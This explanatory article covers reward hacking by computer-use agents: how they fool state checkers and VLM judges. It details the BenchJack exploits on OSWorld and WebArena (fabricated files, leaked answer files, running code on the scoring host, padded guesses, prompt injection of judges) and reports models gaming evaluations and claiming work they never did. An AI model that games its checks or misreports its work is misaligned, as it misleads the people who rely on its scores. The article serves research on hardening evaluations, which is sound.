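# How computer-use agents game state checks and vision-language judges in reinforcement learning

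## How computer-use agents are scored, and what counts as gaming

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a desktop, browser or phone by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Developers build these agents on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and increasingly train them by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored highly more likely.

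Most computer-use agents are scored by a state checker or a VLM judge. A state checker is a script that inspects files, settings, databases or application state after the agent stops and returns a score; papers also call this rule-based, functional or programmatic evaluation. A VLM judge is a vision-language model that takes the instruction and some record of the attempt, usually screenshots, and outputs a verdict on whether the agent did the task. Both rely on evidence that normally accompanies a completed task, such as a file in the right folder or a confirmation message on the screen. An agent can sometimes produce that evidence without doing the task. Researchers call it gaming or reward hacking when the agent earns its score this way, and training on such scores can make the behaviour more frequent.

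### The training loop

Suppose a user writes, "The total on my travel expenses sheet is wrong. Correct it and put a PDF of the sheet on my Desktop." To turn this into a training task, a developer prepares a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, and resets it to the same state before each attempt. A set-up script then opens the workbook, expenses.ods, in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. The sheet lists twelve receipts, but the formula beneath them adds up only the first eleven, so it shows 3,940 instead of the correct total, 4,310.

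The agent receives the request and a screenshot. It writes a line or two of reasoning and an action, such as a click at particular coordinates. The machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. Each attempt is called a rollout, and its record (the request, the screenshots, the agent's reasoning and its actions) is called a trajectory. The scorer runs only at the end. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of the field by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the usual reward as 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with nothing for the steps along the way.

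For training on live machines, the method that comes up most often in this literature is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A training update needs a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect on a given task, to tell a good attempt from an easy task. Earlier methods train a second model to predict it. GRPO instead runs the policy (the agent model in training) several times on the same task and takes the group's average score as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i in a group of n is

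Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy. If every attempt in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that task, a limitation that *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, sets out to ease.

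When scores are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group passes, the formula gives each passing attempt an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing one −√(p/(1 − p)). If the agent makes eight attempts at the expenses task and two succeed, those two get +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58. If the scorer also wrongly passes one of the failures, that attempt and the two real successes all get +1.29. Scoring errors like this have the largest effect on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail and the scorer wrongly passes one, that attempt gets +2.65, the largest value possible in a group of eight, whereas a correct scorer would have produced no learning signal.

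*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so the update reinforces a click that faked a result as much as the clicks that did real work.

### What a state checker reads

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, 268 within a single application and 101 across several. Researchers have since used it widely to test and train agents. Most of the tasks would take a person a few minutes. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the median task takes six steps (for example, filling the background of an open image with green), while a rare one, which involves grading multiple-choice exams and entering the marks in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

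Each task has a configuration file that specifies the set-up and the scoring. Once the agent stops, a post-processing step makes the evidence readable, for example by saving an open document or bringing a window to the front. A getter function then fetches the evidence, which may be a file, the browser's cookies, a description of the elements on screen or a current value from a live website. An evaluator function compares this evidence with the expected result and returns a number between 0 and 1. The library has 134 evaluator functions, and a task can combine several of them with "and" or "or". Thirty tasks are impossible by design because they require features that the software lacks, and on those the agent gets the point by declaring failure.

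The OSWorld documentation describes a real task similar to the expenses task. The agent has to save an open web page to the Desktop as a PDF, with the default file name and no margins. The getter fetches one file from one exact path. The environment generates its own PDF from the same web address, and a function called compare_pdfs compares the two.

A shorter script for the expenses task could fetch expenses.pdf from the Desktop, extract its text, and return 1 if the text contains 4,310. This script never opens the workbook, so the score doesn't depend on whether the formula now covers all twelve receipts. The script also doesn't check how the agent produced the PDF.

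Better scripts exist, but they take labour. Xie and colleagues estimate that writing and examining one evaluation took about two person-hours. The whole benchmark took nine computer science students roughly 1,800 hours, including about 400 hours of double-checking. Even so, they acknowledge that more time and more red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the checks) could further reduce false positives and false negatives. According to the OSWorld project page, the maintainers released a revision called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, which repaired tasks that users had reported, and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026.

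### What a VLM judge reads

A VLM judge receives the request, a general prompt that asks whether the agent fulfilled it, and some portion of the trajectory, so it doesn't need a script for each task. Implementations differ mainly in which portion of the trajectory they give the judge.

Some judges see only the end of an attempt. WebRL, a training system for web agents that Hu and colleagues survey, uses a trained reward model to judge success from the final states. In the expenses task, the last screenshot might show the Desktop with an icon labelled expenses.pdf, which is evidence that the file exists but of very little else. Other judges see every screenshot. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), which presents a test set for judges of this kind, reports that the prompt in ZeroGUI, another training system, has the model caption each screenshot in turn and then assess the whole sequence.

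*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course in its common protocol for comparing 27 judges. By default, each judge gets the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. The paper also tests windows of one to sixteen screenshots. With the default input, a judge of the expenses task could read that the agent extended the formula by one row and exported the sheet, even if the screenshots show neither step. But the agent wrote much of that evidence itself, and a confident account of work it never did has the same form as a true one.

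A fourth design selects which screenshots to examine closely. In the framework of Wan and colleagues, one component writes a short text entry on what changed at each step, and another names the screen element that each click hit. A third component reads the resulting timeline. If something is unclear, it picks one screenshot and sends a question about it to a fourth component, for up to eight rounds. For the expenses task, the question might be which total appears in the export preview. The argument for this design is that the verdict often depends on a small detail in one image, which a model reads less well when the input includes dozens of other screenshots.

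The output varies too. The rival judges that Wan and colleagues tested return a plain pass or fail. Theirs rates the attempt on seven scales, such as completion progress and the reliability of the evidence for success, and a small regression model turns the ratings into a trajectory score S. It also sorts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. For an attempt of N steps with step scores s₁ to s_N, the reward is

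R = S + (2/N) × (s₁ + … + s_N)

or the trajectory score plus twice the average step score. R then takes the place of r in the GRPO formula, so a partly finished attempt can rank above a hopeless one.

### Hidden state and visible screens

Hu and colleagues model the agent's situation as a partially observable decision process. The machine's latent state includes application memory, files, databases and network conditions, and the screen shows only part of it. The difference between the latent state and what the screen shows is the clearest way to tell the two scorers apart.

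A state checker reads the latent state directly, but only the items its author thought to fetch. Any two final states that match on those items get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere. In the expenses task, for example, a corrected workbook and an untouched one get the same score as long as expenses.pdf contains 4,310. A VLM judge can score any task that a person can describe, including "draw me a picture", for which no script could list all the acceptable results. But it can use only what appeared on the screen or in the agent's text. If the agent never opened the exported PDF, the judge cannot directly check whether the file contains the new total or the old one.

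Developers therefore tend to use state checkers for their relative precision, since a pass depends on the actual contents of the machine, and VLM judges for coverage and to avoid writing a script for every task. Hu and colleagues class state checks among "verifiable" rewards but caution against assuming that they are complete or impossible to game.

A state checker takes hours to write but very little to run. At two hours each, checkers for the 10,905 tasks behind Wan and colleagues' training data would take nearly 22,000 hours to write. Checkers also need upkeep. Each application needs its own parser, which a software update can break, and a stored answer becomes outdated when a live website changes. A VLM judge needs no labour per task, but every verdict costs money. It can also score old recordings for which no live machine remains. Sun and colleagues estimate that judging their 1,019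 trajectories once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or roughly ten and four cents a verdict. A training run may need millions of verdicts, which pushes developers towards smaller and less accurate judges.

### False positives, false negatives and gaming

A false positive is a failed attempt that the scorer marks as a success, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it marks as a failure. The table shows how five attempts at the expenses task might be scored by the short script and by a judge that reads the last few screenshots and the agent's text.

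| What the agent does | Task done? | State checker | VLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the formula, saves, exports expenses.pdf | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Does the same but names the file travel-corrected.pdf | Yes | Fail (false negative) | Pass |
| Exports the PDF first and corrects the formula afterwards | No | Fail | Pass (false positive) if it overlooks the order |
| Types 4,310 into a blank document and exports that as expenses.pdf | No | Pass (false positive) | Fail if the screenshots show the blank document |
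| Changes nothing and reports that the corrected PDF is on the Desktop | No | Fail | Pass (false positive) if it relies on the report |

Researchers usually decide whether a verdict is false by comparing it with human annotators' judgments, but the annotators' rules differ between studies. The Youtu-Agent Team asks whether the final state matches the instruction and whether the agent caused harmful side effects that someone would have to repair. Unnecessary clicks don't count against the agent. Sun and colleagues also fail any answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through the environment, even if it is correct, so an agent that answers correctly from memory could fail in their study and pass in another. Annotators would disagree about some attempts under any rule. For example, an agent that types 4,310 over the broken formula delivers a correct PDF, but the total will be wrong again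 as soon as the user adds a receipt.

Studies measure scoring errors by false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the scorer passes; precision, the share of passes that are real successes; and negative predictive value, the share of fail verdicts that are right. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, a scorer that passes every success and one in ten failures issues 55 passes, and its precision is 91%. If only 10 succeed, it issues 19 passes, 9 of them wrong, and its precision falls to 53%. A weak agent at the start of training rarely succeeds, so a large share of its rewards may be undeserved even if the scorer looks reliable on a balanced test set. Human re-checks have found that state checks and vision-language judges both pass some failed attempts and fail some successful ones.

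Gaming is behaviour that earns the score without doing the task. It always involves a false positive, but an honest mistake can also produce one. The agent that exports the PDF too early was trying to do what the user asked and got the order wrong. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) call a broader pattern of this sort silent semantic drift. The agent departs from the user's goal, perhaps by choosing the wrong setting, then continues with steps that each look sensible, and in a fair number of cases declares the task done. A scorer that passes such a run has made an error, but the agent's actions were not aimed at the scorer.

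The PDF made from a blank document, by contrast, is fabricated state, meaning files, settings or screens produced to satisfy the scorer without the work they are meant to prove. Making it makes sense only as a way to satisfy the script, not as help for the user. The agent can learn this without having read the script, because one rollout that finds the trick by chance while the rest of its group fails earns the +2.65 in the earlier calculation.

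Training can also turn a mistake into gaming. The update depends on the score and not on why the agent acted, so it reinforces a lucky mistake exactly as it reinforces a trick. If a judge keeps passing attempts that export first, and those attempts are easier to complete, the policy may make a habit of exporting first, even if it first did so by mistake. A single trajectory is therefore often not enough to tell whether an agent gamed its scorer. It helps if the agent's written reasoning mentions the check, or if the score rises during training while an independent measure of success stays flat. A researcher who breaks a checker on purpose shows that it can be exploited, but not whether agents in training will find the exploit.

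## Security audits of state checkers

In a security audit of a state checker, the auditor tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. In spring 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built software that automates these audits. They applied it to more than a dozen agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. WebArena has 812 browser tasks, such as shopping, posting on a forum and managing a website's content.

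In early April, the group's *We Scored 100% on AI Benchmarks Without Solving a Single Problem* (Wang, 2026) described an audit of 13 benchmarks that yielded 45 working exploits. Later that month, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported the group's scores on eight benchmarks, which were 100% or nearly 100% on six, about 98% on another, and 73% on OSWorld. In May, the group's *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced an auditing tool called BenchJack and reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. This time the exploits passed all 369 OSWorld tasks and all 812 WebArena tasks.

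### How BenchJack works

BenchJack gives a fixed series of instructions to a coding agent, an AI model that reads, writes and runs programs. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code, which audits in three stages.

The auditor first reads the benchmark's code to find out which program starts an evaluation, which functions assign scores, where the task files are, and what kind of machine the tested agent runs on. It then marks every point where data that the tested agent controls enters the scoring code.

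In the next step, the flaw scan, the auditor checks the code for eight known kinds of flaw. Conventional code-analysis tools help find flaws that follow a fixed pattern, such as a scoring function that executes text as a program. To find logic errors, which have no such pattern, the auditor has to read the code and compare it with the task. The auditor records each flaw's location and severity, and the tasks it affects.

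In the last stage, exploit construction, the auditor writes a program that scores as many points as possible. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and may not alter any code before the evaluation begins. It may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run. If the benchmark includes its own agent software, a script replaces the AI model and returns prepared actions without attempting the task. The auditor then revises the exploit to work on more tasks, and a validation step checks that the exploit followed these rules.

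The auditor records flaws during the scan, before it tests any of them, so the 219 flaws include some that no exploit has confirmed. The count is also a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is, because most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task, and one flaw in shared scoring code can do more damage than dozens of errors in individual tasks.

### The eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues compiled their list from earlier reports of reward hacking, mostly in coding benchmarks. The table gives an example of each kind from OSWorld or WebArena.

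| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the checker share files, a process or a machine | WebArena's task files sit on the machine that runs the agent's browser |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | WebArena's task files contain the answers in plain text |
| Remote code execution | The checker runs text that the agent controls as a program | One OSWorld checker does this with a list it fetches from the virtual machine |
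| Prompt injection of a model judge | The agent's answer enters the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off from the grading instructions | Some WebArena checks send the answer to a language model in this way |
| Weak string matching | The checker accepts any answer that contains the expected text | A WebArena answer that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes many "how many" tasks |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The code awards points without testing what it should test | On impossible tasks, OSWorld's checker looks only at whether the agent gave up |
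| Trusting untrusted output | The checker accepts evidence that the agent could have made itself | OSWorld's checkers compare files and settings from the agent's own machine |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | OSWorld doesn't restrict the agent's administrator rights or network access |

Across the ten benchmarks, remote code execution was the most severe type of flaw, because anyone who controls the scoring program can set every score. Weak string matching and prompt injection were among the mildest, since their effect depends on the task or the judging model. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone but make other flaws easier to exploit.

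Most of these flaws have an obvious fix in principle, such as moving an answer file or no longer executing text. Trusting untrusted output is harder to avoid on a desktop, because the evidence of the agent's work is stored where the agent can change it. A script that checks a spreadsheet, for example, has to read a file that the agent controlled throughout the attempt.

### Fabricated state and giving up in OSWorld

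OSWorld's scoring program runs on a host computer outside the virtual machine, so an agent can't simply edit it. But it fetches its evidence from inside the virtual machine. Wang and colleagues found that on about 300 of the 369 tasks, an agent could skip the underlying work and create only the minimum file or output that satisfies the comparison. The expenses PDF made from a blank document is an example.

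On these 300 tasks, the checker can't detect how the state arose, but the harm to the user if an agent takes the shortcut probably varies a good deal. BenchJack's auditor could look up the expected value in the task files. Without that access, an agent would often have to do part of the task to learn what to fabricate. To fake the expenses PDF, for instance, it would still have to add up twelve receipts. On some tasks, the requested result is itself a piece of state, such as a changed setting. An agent that writes the correct value straight into a configuration file has arguably done what the user wanted, even if it never opened the settings menu.

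The checker for the 30 impossible tasks checks only whether the agent's last action declares failure, so an agent that quits immediately gets the same score as one that first searched the menus for the missing feature. An agent that gives up on every task in the benchmark therefore scores 30 out of 369, or 8%.

This reward could do more damage in training than one might expect from the 8%. If a policy gives up at the first step in one attempt out of a hundred, about one in thirteen groups of eight attempts will contain at least one such attempt. If the task is impossible and the other seven attempts keep trying, the one that quit gets the maximum advantage of +2.65. On a possible task, giving up gets a negative advantage only if another attempt in the group succeeds, so quitting isn't penalized when all eight fail. A weak policy that trains on a mixture of impossible tasks and tasks that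 are too hard for it could therefore learn to give up whether or not a task is possible.

The last route is to run code on the host computer. One OSWorld task concerns the desktop's list of favourite applications. Its checker fetches that list from the virtual machine as text and then executes the text as a program on the host. An agent that replaced the list with its own program could overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks.

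This is probably why the May result was higher than the April one. The 73% that Buntz reported amounts to about 269 tasks, and his article doesn't explain how the exploit agent passed them or why it missed the rest. But fabricating state and giving up both work one task at a time, and together they cover roughly 330 tasks, or 89%. An exploit that used only such methods, and less thoroughly than BenchJack did, could easily have ended at 73%. Running code on the host covers every task at once. If this explanation is right, the increase to 100% came from a better exploit and not from a change in OSWorld.

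The audit probably covered the repaired version of the benchmark, because BenchJack normally downloads a repository's latest copy. The repaired tasks and code are in the same repository as the originals, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

### Leaked answers in WebArena

WebArena's checkers compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer, compare the address of its final page with a reference address, or look for required content on a page. The references are stored with the request in the task's configuration file. Wang's April post reported that one file held the reference answers to all 812 tasks in plain text, on the same file system as the agent. It demonstrated the leak with a short program that opened the file, found the current task's answer and returned it.

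A browser agent normally can't run a program like that, because it can only click, type and visit addresses. BenchJack found an exploit that uses only those actions. WebArena's browser accepted addresses of files on the local disk, so the agent could open the task's configuration file as if it were a web page and read the answer. It then submitted the answer or went to the reference address.

An agent could have carried out only part of the WebArena exploit. For checks on page content, the exploit used a substitute site that displayed the required text. For checks that rely on a language model, the script that replaced the agent's model also replaced the judge and returned favourable verdicts. An agent in an ordinary run cannot replace the judge, so the total of 812 is somewhat higher than an agent could achieve alone, although an agent that submitted the exact reference answer would probably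 also satisfy a real judge.

An agent can also exploit WebArena without access to the answers. For 335 tasks, the score depends only on string matching, and in many cases the checker accepts any response that contains the expected text. A response that lists every whole number up to 999 passes such a check if the correct answer is "6". If the response also includes "yes", "no" and a few other common replies, it passes a range of unrelated tasks.

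### One round of patches and three

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the flaws could be repaired automatically. They paired BenchJack with another coding agent, the defender, which read the working exploit and the list of flaws and changed the benchmark's code. BenchJack then audited the new version from the start and tried to build a new exploit. These steps were to repeat until no exploit worked or the remaining flaws required a redesign.

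The repeat audit changed the results substantially. Almost all of the old exploits failed against the patched code, which made the patches look successful. New exploits gave the following results after one round.

| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before | After one round | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Long lists of likely answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Waiting three times, then giving up |
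| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | 33% | 15% | Interfering with checks that ran in the agent's own sandbox |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 100% | 23% | Forged test results in some projects |
| NetArena (networks) | 99% | 69% | Altering a code library that the checker also used |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 100% | 80% | Forged test results |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 90% | 90% | Substitute testing programs |
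| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 100% | 95% | A substitute for the program that runs the tests |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 99% | 99% | Answers recovered from public data |
| FrontierSWE (software) | 100% | 100% | A score file written before the checker ran |

The researchers ran two more rounds on the four benchmarks at the top of the table. OSWorld and WebArena fell to 0%, and the other two fell below 10%.

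Most of the benchmarks that resisted patching let the agent and the checker share a machine, often with administrator rights for the agent. Terminal-Bench shows why new code doesn't help much there. The defender surrounded the test output with random markers that the agent couldn't guess, so that the checker would ignore anything forged outside them. The next exploit replaced the program that runs the tests, and its forged results appeared between the genuine markers. A real fix would be to run the tests on a separate machine. MLE-bench resisted patching because its test questions come from public competitions on Kaggle and keep their original identifiers, so an agent with internet access can look up the answers.

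Wang and colleagues conclude that, across all ten benchmarks, patches held best when the evidence came from a different process, container or user account than the agent's. They cite OSWorld's separate host computer as an example of good isolation, but they also list OSWorld among the benchmarks that code changes alone can't defend, because its evidence still comes from the agent's machine.

In the first round of patches to OSWorld, the defender stopped the host from executing the list of favourite applications and required at least three other actions before a declaration of failure could count. It also gave an automatic zero to any task whose expected value came from the virtual machine, since the agent could have shaped both sides of the comparison. None of these changes prevents an agent from creating a file that matches a fixed expected value. The 0% after three rounds means that BenchJack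 could no longer build a working exploit, but it doesn't establish that OSWorld now detects fabricated state.

A result of 0% also depends on how strong the attacker is. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, ran a comparable loop on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with a fairly weak model as both attacker and defender. They then had stronger models attack the finished checkers. Claude Opus 5, which could see the checker's code, still cheated successfully in 63% of attempts, down from 99% before the repairs.

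Patching a checker can also make it reject honest work, which a hack rate doesn't measure. The automatic zero in OSWorld prevents hacks on a task by making the task impossible to pass, even honestly. Wang and colleagues report how many tasks remained hackable after patching, but not how many honest solutions still passed. In one comparison, Zeng and colleagues repaired each checker once, after collecting up to 15 successful attacks. The pass rate of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts fell from 94% to 83% when they accepted the repairs without testing them on honest solutions, but stayed at 94% when they required each repair to accept known good solutions and a fresh honest attempt. Stricter checks could worsen a problem OSWorld already appears to have, since *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) judged that 8 of 57 failures recorded by OSWorld were valid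 solutions.

### Which exploits could a policy find in training?

An audit shows that an exploit exists. BenchJack's exploits use only actions that an agent could take, but the auditor designed them after reading the scoring code, which a policy in training normally can't see. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown frontier models using these exploits in ordinary runs, and that a model might struggle to devise some of them. They reply mainly that models already cheat unprompted in other settings. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than 30% of its evaluation runs.

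Zeng and colleagues offer better evidence on how much the source code matters. They instructed three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without showing them the checkers. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the code, had passed every Terminal-Bench task it tried.

In the experiment with 102 tasks, Zeng and colleagues also compared the same models with and without the checker's code, before any repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully in 23% of attempts without the code and 83% with it. The rates were 44% and 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% and 99% for Claude Opus 5. Hiding the code therefore helps, but it helped least against Claude Opus 5, which had the highest success rate without it.

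These numbers don't transfer directly to a desktop policy in training. The models in the experiment were told to cheat and worked at a command line, where replacing a file or a program takes one step. A computer-use agent has no such instructions and may need many clicks to do the same. But it makes a very large number of attempts, and training reinforces any that happen to score. It may also have seen the OSWorld and WebArena code before reinforcement learning began, since both repositories are public.

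The exploits also differ in how easily a policy could come across them. Declaring failure takes a single action that every OSWorld agent already has. A policy could gradually learn to pad its answers, because a response with two guesses passes a loose text check more often than a response with one. Fabricating a file is harder, but the request often names the file and its location, as the expenses request does, and an agent that takes a shortcut when a task is difficult may produce the file without trying to fool the checker. Opening WebArena's answer file requires an exact path that nothing on the screen reveals. To take over OSWorld's host computer, an agent would have to write a working program into a list of favourite applications, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

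The flaw that probably brought the OSWorld score to 100% may therefore matter less for reinforcement learning than flaws that affect fewer tasks. It is also the easiest to fix, since the defender removed it in the first round by reading the list as data instead of executing it. Fabricated state is easier to reach than this flaw and harder to remove.

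## How often each scorer is wrong when checked by people

If a scorer already passes some failed attempts, a policy can game it without an exploit as elaborate as an auditor's. Several studies measure how often scorers err by comparing their verdicts with human labels on ordinary runs, where nobody tried to fool the scorer. They suggest that state checkers err mostly by rejecting valid work and VLM judges mostly by accepting failed work.

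### Precision, recall and Cohen's kappa

The counterpart of precision is recall, the share of real successes that a scorer passes. A scorer can usually raise one at the expense of the other by becoming stricter or more lenient. Many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of attempts on which the scorer and the human labels agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree, on average, if the scorer gave the same number of passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

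The table shows three invented scorers on 100 attempts, 40 of them real successes.

| | Lenient scorer | Strict scorer | Scorer that fails everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes passed (of 40) | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| Failures passed (of 60) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 60% |
| Precision | 75% | 100% | undefined |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0 |

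By chance alone, the lenient scorer and the people checking it would both pass 0.40 × 0.48 of the attempts and both fail 0.60 × 0.52, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.68.

The lenient and strict scorers have the same accuracy and similar kappas but would train a policy differently. A quarter of the lenient scorer's rewards go to failed attempts. The strict scorer never rewards a failure, but it wrongly rejects some successes. A rejected success gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group passes, which may teach the agent to avoid some valid methods. When the concern is gaming, the false-positive rate therefore matters more than accuracy or kappa.

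### Errors by state checkers

AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025) is an early large comparison of scripts with human labels. Expert annotators labeled 1,302 trajectories from four agent models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Wan and colleagues quote its results for the benchmarks' own scripts as 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall. About one in six of the trajectories that the scripts passed were actually failures, and the scripts rejected 44% of the real successes.

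The annotators judged 356 of the 1,302 attempts successful, or 27%. If the scripts were tested on runs with the same success rate, they wrongly rejected about 12 of every 100 attempts and wrongly passed about 3, which would be a false-positive rate of 4%.

The human labels contain errors too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an expert re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the annotators had labelled successful and rejected 8. In one of these, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. With stricter labels, some of the scripts' apparent false rejections would count as correct, and some of their passes would count as wrong.

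Wan and colleagues ran a second check on OmniGUIRewardBench, a benchmark whose labels come from scripts. A judge built on OpenAI's Codex agent scored about 1,000 of its trajectories and disagreed with the script on 71. A human reviewer examined these without knowing which verdict came from which scorer, and agreed with the judge on 48 and the script on 23. The scripts were wrong on at least about 5% of the trajectories and the judge on at least about 2%. The true rates could be higher, since the reviewer saw only the disagreements and would have missed cases where both scorers were wrong. The paper also doesn't report how many of the scripts' 48 errors were successful trajectories marked as failures and how many were failed ones marked as successes.

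The causes Wan and colleagues identify, such as unanticipated solutions and outdated stored answers, would mostly make a script reject correct work. A script can pass incorrect work when it tests less than the task requires, as the short script for the expenses task does.

The repairs in OSWorld-Verified show that such errors occur but are a poor guide to how often, because they were made in response to users' reports. Users have more reason to complain when a capable agent gets no credit for a finished task than when it gets a point it didn't earn, so these reports probably underrepresent wrong passes. Dong and colleagues found valid solutions among OSWorld's recorded failures, but this too is evidence only of wrong rejections.

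### How OSReward tests judges

The OSReward benchmark of Sun and colleagues is the broadest test of VLM judges so far. It uses newly collected runs because scripts had labelled many of the runs in older benchmarks, and errors in those labels would look like errors by the judges.

Annotators wrote about 1,500 requests for agents to carry out on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. Colleagues checked the requests and removed any that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, leaving about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the remaining requests. An automatic filter discarded runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a website blocking the agent.

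Three annotators each read every screenshot, action and line of reasoning in the remaining 1,128 runs, then independently labelled each run and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and issued the final label. The team dropped 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took about 800 hours.

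Sun and colleagues also selected a hard subset of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of these runs are failures, many of which look like completed tasks. Senior reviewers re-examined every candidate and corrected 18 labels.

The next table gives both kinds of error for some of the judges. Sun and colleagues trained the judge OS-Shepherd-9B from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

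| Judge | Failures passed, full set | Successes rejected, full set | Failures passed, hard subset | Successes rejected, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 3% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 99% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 1% | 86% | 2% |
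| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

Across the 27 judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. About two-thirds of all mistakes were passes for tasks that the agent had left incomplete. A few judges, such as GPT-5.2, were strict instead and rejected many real successes.

On the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge at 69.7%. Marking every run as a failure would score about as well, because about 70% of the runs are failures. The judges averaged 52%. They were least accurate on Windows runs and most accurate on phone runs. They caught planning mistakes, which often show up in the agent's written reasoning, more easily than misread screens or misplaced clicks.

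Two of the paper's case studies give examples of these wrong passes. In one, the user's request required running "git status", a command that reports changes in a software project. The agent's account implied that it had done so, but the command and its output never appeared in the terminal. In the other, the agent entered a plausible formula in LibreOffice Calc and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the cells it used visibly contained nonzero numbers. Several judges accepted false successes of this kind. Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to judges' reliance on the agent's own text.

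### What these error rates mean for rewards

Even the best judges lose much of their precision when the policy rarely succeeds. At Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, about 14% of the attempts it passed would be failures on OSReward's mix of successes and failures. If the policy succeeded on one attempt in ten, 52% of its rewards would go to failures, or 83% with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge.

Combining several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. For almost every run, at least one of the 27 judges gave the right verdict, but a vote can't identify which one. More thinking time also helped little, raising the accuracy of a weak judge by 2.8 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4.

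Judges are also inconsistent. When Sun and colleagues had a judge score the same runs again, with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of its verdicts changed. These random changes add noise to individual rewards but don't favour any particular behaviour. Errors that recur whenever an agent does a certain thing are easier to exploit, because a policy can learn to trigger them.

Sun and colleagues also compared judges with scripts on existing benchmarks. Even the best judges disagreed with the scripts on about a quarter of desktop runs. On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge passed and the script failed, and they were more common on runs of more than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues read this as more evidence that judges are lenient, which fits their human-labelled results. But scripts also sometimes reject valid work, which would produce the same pattern. In Wan and colleagues'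 re-check, the judge was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. People would have to review the OSWorld cases to establish how many were the judges' mistakes.

### Training a stricter judge

Sun and colleagues built OS-Shepherd to be a judge that is cheap enough for training and less lenient than other small models. To get training labels without human work, they collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong judges and kept only the trajectories on which those judges nearly all agreed. This produced about 97,000 examples from 70,000 trajectories, and each example includes a written justification for the model to imitate.

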